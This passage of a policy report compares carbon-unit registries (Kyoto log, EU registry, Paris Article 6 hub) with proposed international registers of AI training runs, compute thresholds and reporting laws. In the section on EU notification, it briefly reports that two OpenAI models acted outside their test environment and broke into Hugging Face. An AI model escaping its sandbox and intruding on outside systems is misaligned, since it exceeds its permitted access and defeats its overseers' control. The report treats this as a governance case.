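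No one in these cases created an unauthorised unit or sold the same unit to two buyers at once. Thieves moved genuine allowances, the tax fraudsters traded genuine ones, and Hungary gave up one unit for every credit it sold. Sartor points out that the frauds left the total number of allowances unchanged, so they did not weaken the EU's limit on emissions.

The thefts were a limited test of the log's protection against counterfeit units. The thieves had a strong motive to create units, but they stole the passwords of account holders, who could only move existing units. Issuing new ones required control of a state's own functions in its registry. If someone had gained that control, the log should have rejected any units beyond the state's assigned amount, but no published case shows this happening.

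There is better evidence that the log stopped ordinary errors from spreading. In 2010, a tenth of terminations happened because a registry's records disagreed with the log's. At that year's traffic and the later termination rate of 1 per cent, this would be about 300 proposals a year. Without a central record, some of the units in those proposals could have reached a buyer in another country before anyone found the mistake.

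The evidence on deliberate over-issuance is much weaker. The published accounts contain no sign that any state exceeded its assigned amount, but the administrator did not publish a separate count of rejected attempts. The lack of recorded violations could be due to the log's check, the annual expert reviews, or large surpluses that meant some states did not need extra units.

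## What replaced the log: the EU's single registry and the Paris Agreement system

Two newer systems have taken over most of the log's functions, and they differ greatly in how much control they centralise. In 2012 the European Union moved its members' registries onto one platform run by the European Commission. Under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that followed the Kyoto Protocol, a state can choose whether a central system checks its transfers.

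### One platform for Europe's registries

Thefts from the national registries led to many of the later security rules, but the EU had already decided on a single registry before they happened. According to the UNFCCC, a 2009 directive required a single registry system to hold all allowances from 1 January 2012. In March 2009, ten months before the first phishing emails, the EU and its members told other registry administrators that they planned to consolidate.

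Kyoto's rules still required each state to have a distinct national registry. In February 2010 the EU, its members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway described a shared platform on which each state would keep its own accounts and its own administrator. Governments outside the project assessed how the change would affect them and agreed to it. The log's administrator found the plan technically feasible, within the log's budget and consistent with the rule on distinct registries.

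The Commission postponed the launch from January to summer 2012. Testers checked the new software in December 2011 and April 2012, partly to confirm that the registries were distinct from one another. The UNFCCC reported that 29 registries, including the EU's own, began operating on the platform on 19 June 2012.

The same account could hold both allowances and Kyoto units, so the European Commission required the platform to conform to the Kyoto data exchange standards. The Commission's *Technical requirements of the registries system* also required the EU's own technical specification to be consistent with those standards. Any new version of the software had to pass tests before it could connect to either log.

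A shared platform could also spread a fault to every registry on it. On one night in August 2012 and another in October, reconciliation showed that the records of 29 registries did not match the log's. The UNFCCC says similar incidents caused both cases but does not explain them. Since 29 registries had just moved to the platform, a fault there or in its connection to the log probably caused the mismatches. Separate systems would rarely have all failed on the same night, although each would have needed its own repair.

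### How allowances left the log

Until 2012 an EU allowance was also a Kyoto unit, so both the EU's log and the international log had to approve its transfer. The draft regulation for the new registry made an allowance an entry in the EU's system only, and the international log had no mandate over transfers that did not involve Kyoto units.

Governments still had to account for the trade under the treaty. If German power stations emitted more because they had bought Polish allowances, Germany's national emissions rose and it needed more Kyoto units. The draft therefore provided for an annual clearing, in which governments would transfer assigned amount units to each other to match the year's net trade in allowances. If Polish firms had sold German firms a net 5 million allowances over the year, Poland would transfer 5 million assigned amount units to Germany, and the log would check that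 transfer instead of thousands of sales between companies.

The migration briefly raised the log's traffic in June 2012, but traffic then fell sharply. The change also weakened one of the log's checks, the commitment period reserve. The reserve had limited each sale abroad as it happened, but a state's Kyoto holdings now reflected its firms' trade only after the clearing.

The EU later separated the legal rules as well. When the European Commission wrote a new registry regulation for allowances, it left the Kyoto rules in the 2013 regulation until the end of the second commitment period.

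### Account controls after the thefts

In 2011 the Commission amended its registry regulations to add security provisions that took effect immediately. Thieves had been able to send units to any account with a single stolen password, and the controls that followed were aimed at this weakness.

One control is the trusted-account list, where a firm enters the accounts it intends to send units to. The Swedish Energy Agency describes the procedure in *The Trusted account list*. One representative of the firm proposes an addition and a second must approve it. The firm must then wait four working days, or seven for certain Kyoto accounts, before it can send anything to the new account. The waiting period starts and ends only during the registry's opening hours, from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Central European Time on working days. If the second representative approves an account on a Friday afternoon, the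 firm cannot use it before the following Thursday. Transfers to accounts already on the list are immediate during opening hours.

A thief now needs two passwords to add an account and then has to wait, which gives the firm a chance to notice. The Czech trader who found an empty account in the morning would have had time to stop the transfer. Holcim might not have, since it took eight days to report its loss to the Commission. The opening hours also make it harder to move stolen units through several countries overnight.

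Users also need a second proof of identity to log in. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019) requires a firm's representatives to protect their login details and report any theft to the national administrator immediately. Until someone reports a problem, the administrator may assume that anyone who logs in successfully is the real representative, which leaves much of the responsibility for catching a theft with the account holder.

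There appears to be no published count of thefts before and after these controls, so their effect is unproven. The controls should make thefts like those of 2010 and 2011 much harder, but they would do little against tax fraud, because the account's owner wants the transfer to go through.

The EU registry makes more information public than the Kyoto log did. Its public website lists transactions, account holders, firms' verified emissions and whether each firm has met its obligations, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

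### The Paris Agreement's choice of registries

Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own emission target but does not receive a fixed stock of units to match it, so a central system has no assigned amount to check the units it issues against. Countries trade by adjusting their accounts. If Ghana cuts emissions by 100,000 tonnes and sells the reduction to Switzerland, Ghana adds 100,000 tonnes to the emissions total it compares with its target, and Switzerland subtracts 100,000 tonnes from its own total. If Ghana left out its adjustment, both countries would count the same cut.

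Ghana sells what the Paris Agreement calls "internationally transferred mitigation outcomes", or Paris units for short. Article 6.2 of the agreement covers trades that states arrange among themselves. Article 6.4 sets up a UN-supervised mechanism that issues a separate kind of credit and succeeds the clean development mechanism.

At Glasgow in 2021, the Paris Agreement's governing body required every state that trades under Article 6.2 to have access to a registry. UNFCCC's *International Registry* (2023) lists what such a registry must track, including unique identifiers, authorisations, transfers, cancellations and the use of units towards a target. Pacific Alliance's *Establishment of registries or other digital infrastructure* (2026) calls these requirements "fairly limited" and notes that registries do not have to connect to one another.

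A state has four main options:

- It can use its own section of an international registry that the UN secretariat runs.
- It can run its own registry and connect it to the secretariat's *interoperability hub*, a central system that checks and relays transfers.
- It can join other states in setting up a separate hub that follows the same technical standards.
- It can keep its registry unconnected and only send in annual reports.

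A registry that needs to exchange data with the registry for UN-supervised credits must connect to the secretariat's hub. By the end of October 2025, 61 states had told the secretariat which registry arrangement they wanted, according to UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches* (2025). Thirty-eight preferred to use a section of the international registry, and 27 were interested in connecting their own registries. Some chose both, and none of the answers was binding.

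### What the hub checks before a transfer

Before a state can sell a Paris unit, it must authorise the unit's use. The UNFCCC's 2024 Baku decision lists what an authorisation must contain, including its duration, the permitted uses and the registry that will track the units. Later changes to the authorisation do not affect units the state has already transferred, unless the original terms allowed this. A buyer can therefore see in advance whether the seller could withdraw its approval.

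Some of the items are weaker. A state has to name the companies involved only "if known", which Climate & Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024) describes as a setback for transparency. It has to state a quantity only "if applicable".

For connected registries, version 1.0 of UNFCCC's *Communication standards for interoperability and recommended practices for transactions* sets out the rest of the process:

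1. The selling state sends its authorisation to the secretariat, which publishes it on a central reporting platform.
2. The state's registry gives the units serial numbers and registers them with the hub. The hub refuses any that overlap with units the registry has registered before.
3. To sell units, the registry locks them in its own database and proposes a transfer. The hub locks them too, so that nobody can include them in a second transaction.
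4. The hub runs its mandatory checks and stops the transfer if any of them fails.
5. The hub runs its configurable checks, which a registry can switch off. If a transfer fails one that is switched on, the hub stops it. If the check is off, the hub only attaches a warning.
6. The buyer's registry collects the proposal, reads any warnings and accepts or rejects it.
7. If the buyer's registry accepts, the seller's registry completes the transfer and notifies the hub, which updates its own record. The buyer's registry may use the units only after it has learned that the transfer is complete.

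The mandatory checks include most of the checks that prevented double selling under Kyoto. Both registries must be operating, the seller's account must hold the units, and the units must not have been used or cancelled. The details of each unit must also match the hub's record.

The configurable checks test whether a state has registered more units than it authorised, whether the units' dates fit the authorisation, and whether the buyer's intended use is one the seller approved. The standards recommend leaving these checks on.

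The Paris system is weaker than the Kyoto log at preventing states from issuing too many units. A state could not switch off the Kyoto log's limit on issuance, but it can disable the hub's quantity check when it registers its own Paris units, because no buyer is involved yet. It then receives only a warning. If the state's authorisation gave no quantity, there is no limit to check.

Buyers have some protection at the transfer stage. The hub can check the seller's data against the latest changes that the original state has announced, and it blocks the transfer if the two do not match. The check runs if either registry has switched it on, so a buyer can use it even if the seller has disabled it.

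The standards forbid registries to send the hub information about who owns an account, and forbid the hub to store any. Like the Kyoto log, the hub therefore could not distinguish a thief with a valid login from the account's owner.

### Slower messages and daily comparisons

Registries have to collect their messages from the hub, preferably every ten minutes and at least every six hours. A small country can therefore run a registry without keeping a server online all day, but a transfer may take hours.

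The hub changes its own record only after the seller's registry has acted, which brings back a risk that Kyoto's later message order had reduced. If the registry removes the units but its confirmation never arrives, the hub will cancel the transfer after 24 hours. The two databases will then no longer match, and the administrators will have to correct the mismatch by hand. Under the standards, the registry's administrator should contact the hub's administrator when this happens.

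Reconciliation should catch such differences quickly. Each day a registry should send the hub its holdings as of midnight and a list of its completed transactions, and the hub must return any differences within 60 seconds. The hub compares individual blocks of units from the start, whereas the Kyoto log normally compared totals first. The daily comparison is recommended, not required, and it covers only connected registries.

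Administrators can also reverse a completed transfer after a manual review, for example if somebody proposed it by accident. The hub administrator coordinates the review and records the reason.

### What happens when two states disagree

Every state that trades under Article 6.2, connected or not, must report each year's transactions in a common electronic format. For unconnected registries, no central body compares the two sides' records until these reports arrive. If Ghana and Switzerland recorded different amounts for a transfer in January, the difference could go unnoticed for a year or more.

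Suppose Ghana reported selling 100,000 units and Switzerland reported buying 120,000. Switzerland would subtract 20,000 tonnes that Ghana had never added. Under the Baku decision, the secretariat's database checks each state's figures for internal consistency and compares them with those of its trading partners. The secretariat would publish the result with the label "Checked, inconsistencies identified".

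The label would not settle which country was right, so both would have to make reasonable efforts to find the error, and whichever was wrong would send a revised report. The secretariat would repeat the check until the figures matched. The decision includes a request that states not count the affected units towards their targets in the meantime if doing so would change their emissions accounts, but the secretariat has no power to freeze the units in a national registry.

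Expert reviewers then decide whether the problem is significant or persistent. If it is, the platform shows how long it has lasted and whether the state has failed to respond. If a problem affects a state's emissions accounts, the secretariat also notifies the trading partners and the treaty's governing body. The decision encourages the lead reviewers to contact the Paris Agreement's compliance committee. It gives nobody the power that Kyoto's enforcement branch had to suspend a state's right to trade.

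The check depends on both states reporting. If either sends nothing, the result is "Null, information for check not available", which would embarrass a state less than an inconsistency. According to the UNFCCC, 16 states had filed initial reports by 15 November 2025, but only four had filed annual figures.

Agreement between two reports can also be weak evidence that they are correct. Countries with connected registries can have the hub fill in their transaction and holdings tables. If two countries both use the hub's data, their reports should match, but any mistake in those data will appear in both. Reports from two unconnected registries are more independent, though errors in them take longer to find.

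Reviewers have so far examined mostly written explanations, so their findings do not show how well the automatic comparison of figures works. The first round, in October 2024, covered the initial reports of Ghana, Guyana, Suriname, Switzerland, Thailand and Vanuatu. In the five reviews finished a year later, reviewers found gaps in areas such as how countries would adjust their accounts and ensure that projects did not raise global emissions.

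### Pilot registries and unpaid costs

States agreed on the outline of this system in 2021, but most of its central infrastructure was still missing in November 2025. The secretariat had an interim reporting platform and a first tool for checking the format of reports. It was only beginning to build checks on their substance, and it did not have enough money to begin buying the full platform.

The Kyoto log had annual fees on a fixed scale. The Paris infrastructure relies heavily on voluntary contributions. In Belém, the governing body expressed concern about a USD 8.0 million shortfall for Article 6.2 work in 2024–2025 and estimated that the work would need another USD 14.1 million over the following two years.

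Developers began building the registries in January 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Development of Paris Agreement Article 6 registry infrastructure begins* (2026). Argus Media's *UN starts carbon market registry development* (2026) reports that the contractor is Trovio and that its work includes both UN registries and the hub. In May the secretariat launched test versions and planned to have the final systems ready at the end of the year, according to Carbon Pulse's *UNFCCC pilots Article 6 registries* (2026). The log cleared hundreds of thousands of transactions a year at its peak, but the hub's design has not yet been tested in a busy market.

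### The dispute over the centre's power

Much of the delay in settling the rules came from disagreement about what the international registry was for. IETA, a business association for carbon markets, describes diverging views on the registry's nature in its *Article 6 Position Briefs ahead of COP29* (2024). It also points out that the rules gave no one explicit authority to decide which credits a state could accept from another registry.

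The Baku decision combines elements of a limited registry, which would only display information about units held elsewhere, and a stronger one, which would issue, hold and transfer units. Registries connected to the international registry can "pull and view" data on UN-supervised credits and transfer the credits themselves. The secretariat must also give any state that asks for it a service for issuing units.

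The practical argument for the stronger version is that many governments have no registry. Sixteen of the 61 states that answered the secretariat wanted help building one, and 19 were interested in the extra services, which include issuing units. A central check can also stop a faulty transfer at once, while comparing annual reports reveals the fault only later, when the buyer may already have used the units.

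The case for a limited centre is that states should keep control of their registries and that a UN serial number might imply UN approval of a unit's quality. Two clauses of the Baku decision address these concerns, though the decision does not attribute them to particular governments. One clarifies that the secretariat does not endorse the quality of units issued through its service. Under the other, the secretariat's help does not involve any supervision of national registries. The communication standards also leave the final acceptance of a transfer to the buyer's registry, so that each state can apply its own laws.

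States also had to decide who would check the identity of firms with accounts in the international registry. In a workshop presentation, the UNFCCC asked for guidance on how to divide this work between governments and the secretariat. Under the terms published in October 2025, a firm needs its government's authorisation to have an account, and the secretariat runs the registry.

The compromise gives small states a ready-made registry without forcing large ones to use it. Its weakness is that a government can avoid checks before a transfer by staying unconnected. Trading partners can refuse to deal with such a government, but the secretariat cannot make it connect.

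| | Kyoto log | EU registry since 2012 | Paris system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | National registries, with a second record of unit holdings in the log | One platform run by the Commission, with separate accounts and an administrator for each state | National registries or sections of the international registry; a hub keeps a second record for connected registries |
| When checks happen | Before transfers between registries, then at regular reconciliations | Before each transfer, after a waiting period for newly trusted accounts | Before transfers and daily for connected registries; after annual reports for all states |
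| Whether the centre can block | Yes, except for sales within a registry outside the EU scheme | Yes, if a transfer fails an automatic check; the Commission can also suspend access after a security breach | Yes for connected registries, though they can switch some checks off; no for unconnected ones |
| Who answers for errors | The state, which could lose its right to trade | The Commission for the platform, national administrators for their accounts, and firms for protecting their login details | The state, which must correct its reports and faces publicity but no trading ban |

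## Who reports AI training runs today, and what an international registry would add

The Kyoto log depended on national registries for its data, and a central log for training runs would need similar sources. Several governments already require AI developers to file reports, but these mostly cover released products or accidents. Among the main rules in Europe, the United States and China, only the EU's AI Act requires a firm to tell an authority how many computing operations it used to train a model.

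| Channel | Who reports | When | What the report contains | Recipient | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Firms placing a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations on the EU market | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will | Estimated operations and the method of estimation | European Commission | A list of models, without trade secrets |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds USD 500 million | At release; normally within 15 days of a serious incident | Intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments, incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Release reports and safety frameworks, but not incident reports |
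| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, on California's pattern | Within 72 hours of establishing that an incident occurred | Safety framework, incidents | State authorities | Safety frameworks |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence opinion, with no compute threshold | Around the launch of the service | Type of algorithm, self-assessment, security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Names of registered services and their providers |
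| OECD reporting framework | Any developer that volunteers | Yearly | Answers about risk management, security and governance | OECD | The answers |

### Notification to the European Commission

A firm that develops a general-purpose model and sells it in the EU under its own name must deal directly with the European Commission, even if the firm is based elsewhere. National authorities that want a model's technical documentation must ask the Commission's AI Office to request it for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU began its carbon market with national registries and later merged them onto one platform, but for AI models it has had firms report to a central body from the start.

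National authorities do have a role in other parts of the AI Act, but many took it up late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure, sets the two-week deadline. The period starts when a model passes 10^25 operations or when the firm learns that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission's guidelines tell firms to estimate the total before the main run begins. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips complete a run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 26 days. The firm planned the run and knew its size in advance, so the period starts before the run passes 10^25 in the middle of day 15. If the period started only then, the firm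 could finish training before its notification was due.

The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it was made. The firm can argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from the estimate and should be exempt from the stricter rules, but the rules apply while the Commission considers the argument. The firm can continue training without the Commission's approval.

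The firm's own files contain much more information. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the AI Office can demand these documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for firms whose models are in the stricter category. The Commission can fine a firm up to EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

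*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* simplified other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left this notification procedure unchanged. Firms with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The duty has gaps that matter for a register. A company that modifies another firm's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a second company could add 7 × 10^24 without having to report it, although that is 70 times the amount that normally makes a model "general-purpose".

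The duty also depends on the EU market, so a laboratory that trains a powerful model for research might have no clear obligation to notify anyone in Europe. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高. If OpenAI had given notice of the training runs, the AI Office could have known beforehand that the models existed, though it would not have learned of the break-in that way.

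### The United States: state laws and voluntary commitments

The US government once required reports that were closer to a register of training runs than anything it requires now. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about ongoing or planned training runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report who possessed the finished model's parameters, how the parameters were protected and what safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the following six months, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule.

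California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers, but it does not require them to disclose how much computation their training runs used. Developers publish a report when they release a model, and the largest also publish a safety framework. These largest firms must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including some that are never released to the public.

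New York's RAISE Act will follow a similar pattern, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state law produces a dated record of each run and its size, which is the basic entry a central log would need.

Both laws could also be short-lived. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the laws' future depends on Congress and the courts.

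The main recent federal step is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining a possible federal law that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the pace of development. He also welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline would let the two governments tell each other about accidents after they happen, but it would not create a register of training runs.

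### China's filings and the OECD questionnaire

China has a large system of AI filings, but it covers public services rather than training runs. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, a company that offers a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The registration includes the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. In practice, officials also look at the training data and the model's answers to sensitive questions.

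These rules cover a small model in a popular app, but not a training run of any size by a company that uses the model only for its own research and offers no public service. China has the administrative machinery for a national registry, with a central authority, provincial offices and published lists, but it would have to require companies to report compute and move the deadline from the launch of a service to the start of training.

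The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects reports directly from AI firms. It opened its reporting framework in February 2025 to monitor a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. Developers answer a long questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations, including several of the largest American developers, took part in the first round.

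Firms are willing to report to an international body, the OECD, when they choose what to disclose. Their reports mostly describe company practice and do not list each training run, and the OECD does not audit them. Firms face no penalty for not reporting, so their participation is weak evidence of how they would respond to questions that touched their commercial secrets.

### Why compute thresholds age

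All the compute thresholds above are fixed. As firms buy more and better chips, more models exceed them each year, so a register fills with ordinary models. Meanwhile, more efficient training lets powerful models stay below them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, falling below a threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. The sixfold figure is an average, and compute requirements will fall faster for some abilities than for others. But even at half that rate, they would fall faster than most legislatures could revise a threshold.

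In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He said that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models, and that reliance on this number had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also said that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

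The statement covers only most models, so Anthropic's largest could still have exceeded 10^26, as another user pointed out in the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Even so, outsiders had badly overestimated many of the runs. They had no registry to consult, and laboratories usually keep these figures secret from competitors.

A lower threshold could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. In October 2026, an Anthropic-drafted bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, warned that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued in November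 that the cost could give richer laboratories an advantage. He put leading models at about 10^27 operations.

The arithmetic partly supports this concern. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for USD 2 an hour, the final run costs about USD 14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much. McCandlish replied in effect that Anthropic would bear more of the burden than most developers, because it trains efficiently and more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. But a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a start-up can, so the amount of work required matters as much as the threshold. An audit might be expensive for a small firm, while a two-line notification would cost almost nothing.

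The number of models above either threshold is expected to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Evaluating each one would be a heavy load for a regulator, but a register could easily record them all, since the Kyoto log at its busiest completed 306 transactions in about eight hours.

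The research group Epoch AI concludes that rules based on compute must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it keeps the register short but leaves more of the efficient models unregistered. Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest run to date. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture about 14 to 16 models a year. It would still miss a model that reached last year's most dangerous capabilities with a small fraction of last year's compute. Setting a moving threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run.

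The compute count has also become less informative. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text took 90 to 99 per cent of the total compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later training stages and from data generated by other models. Regulators often leave the compute used for these out of the count.

One response is to use compute only as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to decide which models warrant notification and closer study. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and add other measures. The AI Act partly follows this approach. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes, and can place a model below it in the stricter category if the model is as capable as the most advanced ones.

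That second power depends on someone noticing the model. The Commission's research centre published studies on thresholds and other criteria in October 2025 (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). Four months later, an internal document listed the criteria for designating such models among the Commission's lower priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

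A register could also record a result of training, such as a model's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text after the initial stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published this figure for their models. A more efficient method lowers the loss even when compute stays the same, so recording it would catch some models that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage, when a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. Two firms' figures are also comparable only if they test their models on the same text.

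### Proposals for international registration

Researchers have proposed several ways to organise reporting between states. They differ mainly in who files the information and who checks it.

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for national registries of large AI models. Each developer would file an entry with its government describing the model's size, training and capabilities, and only the government would check it. The proposal has no equivalent of Kyoto's international transaction log, so there would be no second record to compare, and a false entry would come to light only if officials investigated the firm or an employee spoke up.

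In the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Firms would answer to their own governments, and the organisation would check whether each government's rules and enforcement met a common standard. A state that failed would lose its certificate and, with it, some access to trade in AI products and chips. The nearest Kyoto equivalent is the expert review of each state's inventory and registry, which could end in a suspension. The proposed organisation would not need a list of every training run, but it could hardly judge a government's oversight without seeing some of that government's records.

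Two works from 2025 focus on verification. Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studied how one state could confirm another's claims about AI development without learning its secrets. Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. In both, states would make the claims, and other states or a common body would test them. If evidence from one layer contradicted a declaration, inspectors could check the others before anyone accused the state of cheating. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

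The most restrictive proposal is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put those between 10^22 and 10^24 under international monitoring. States would declare their chips and permitted runs to a central technical body, which would check the declarations through inspections and other intelligence. If there were evidence of a forbidden run, other members could intervene to stop it. If training became six times more efficient each year, the gains would offset a reduction in the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations in about two and a half years, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

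Anthropic's disclosure complicates all plans that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN argues that some of these plans assumed monitored facilities would hold all the compute needed to exploit new algorithms, so states could safely publish the algorithms. If frontier models need fewer operations than outsiders believed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner, which weakens the case for a register as the main safeguard. Governments could still use a register of only the largest runs to track how quickly the required compute is falling.

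These proposals draw mostly on aviation, shipping, finance and arms control. None of them appears to use the Kyoto log as a model, so the comparison with it is an analogy and not a design taken from the proposals.

### What a shared register would add

Under existing rules, a foreign authority can know more about a country's AI firms than that country's own government does. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe, but not in China. It must tell the European Commission the size of the run. SB 53 does not cover the model, because the run used fewer than 10^26 operations, and no federal rule has replaced the one Trump revoked. China receives no report. If the laboratory keeps the model for internal use, the Commission may not receive one either.

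An international registry could close this gap if its members agreed on a reporting duty that began with training instead of sale. Each state would have to collect the same few items from firms in its territory, such as the developer, the planned and actual number of operations, the dates and the location of the chips. The United States would have to restore something like its 2023 duty, and China would have to introduce a new kind of filing. The EU could use its existing notifications for models on its market, though the Commission would need legal authority to share figures that firms regard as trade secrets.

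Members would also have to agree on one way to count operations. The current rules do not produce comparable numbers, because California's law does not require firms to disclose their counts and China's has no threshold. With a single method, governments could see how many large runs took place each year, how large the biggest was, and whether efficient methods were making their threshold obsolete. They could then adjust the threshold using firms' own figures, without waiting for a company to volunteer them as Anthropic did.

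Some of these benefits require only that states collect and pool information. A central log would add more if it could compare a report with a separate record of the same run. The EU's notifications might supply that record for American models on the European market, because the firm would file both at home and in Brussels. Comparing the two filings could expose a clerical error or a missing report, but a firm that wanted to hide a run could leave it out of both.

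## What a central log could check in a training-run report

A Kyoto unit existed only as a record, so the log's database could contain its whole history. A training run happens in a data centre, and the finished model works just as well even if nobody reports the run. The log entry is only a description that somebody supplied. The Kyoto log could not verify emissions either, which is why doubtful project credits passed all its checks.

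### The Kyoto checks applied to training runs

A log can check a report's form, compare the report with other declarations, or compare it with physical evidence. The table shows how much of this the Kyoto checks would cover.

| Kyoto check | Equivalent for a training run | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's identity | The report comes from the national registry named in it | Form |
| Format | All fields are filled in, and the total follows from the other figures | Form |
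| Order of messages | A plan comes before the final report, under the same identifier | Form |
| Duplicates | No two runs have the same identifier or use the same chips at the same time | Between declarations |
| Agreement between two registries | The developer's figures match those of the data centre's owner or another state | Between declarations |
| Limit on a stock | The run fits within the site's registered chips or the state's allowance | Between declarations, unless inspectors have counted the chips |

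A central log for training runs could use the Kyoto log's identity check almost unchanged. According to UNFCCC, the Kyoto log had to recognise a registry's certificate and confirm that the registry named in a message was the one that sent it. The same rule would stop anyone from filing a report in another state's name, but it would not show whether the firm had given its government true figures.

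A format check could include some arithmetic. If a firm reports the hardware figures behind its total, the log can recalculate the total and reject a report that is wrong by a factor of ten. The firm must also state the numerical precision it used, because a chip's speed depends on it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. The check would not catch false figures that are consistent with one another.

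The order of messages could matter more for training runs than it did for Kyoto units. The Kyoto log rejected messages dated in the future or more than two weeks in the past, and follow-ups to transactions that nobody had proposed. Under similar rules, a firm would file a plan before training and a final report afterwards. The log could list plans that never led to a final report. It would also keep the compute estimates from both filings, so officials could ask why a run planned at 1.2 × 10^26 operations finished just under a threshold of 10^26.

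Duplicate entries are a smaller danger in training-run reports than they were under Kyoto. A state could gain by using the same unit twice, but a firm has nothing to gain from reporting a run twice and would instead leave a run out or present one large run as several small ones. Checking for duplicate run identifiers would therefore mostly catch clerical errors, such as two governments counting the same run in their totals. Checking for duplicate chips would be more useful, because if two reports list the same 40,000 chips for the same month, at least one of them is wrong.

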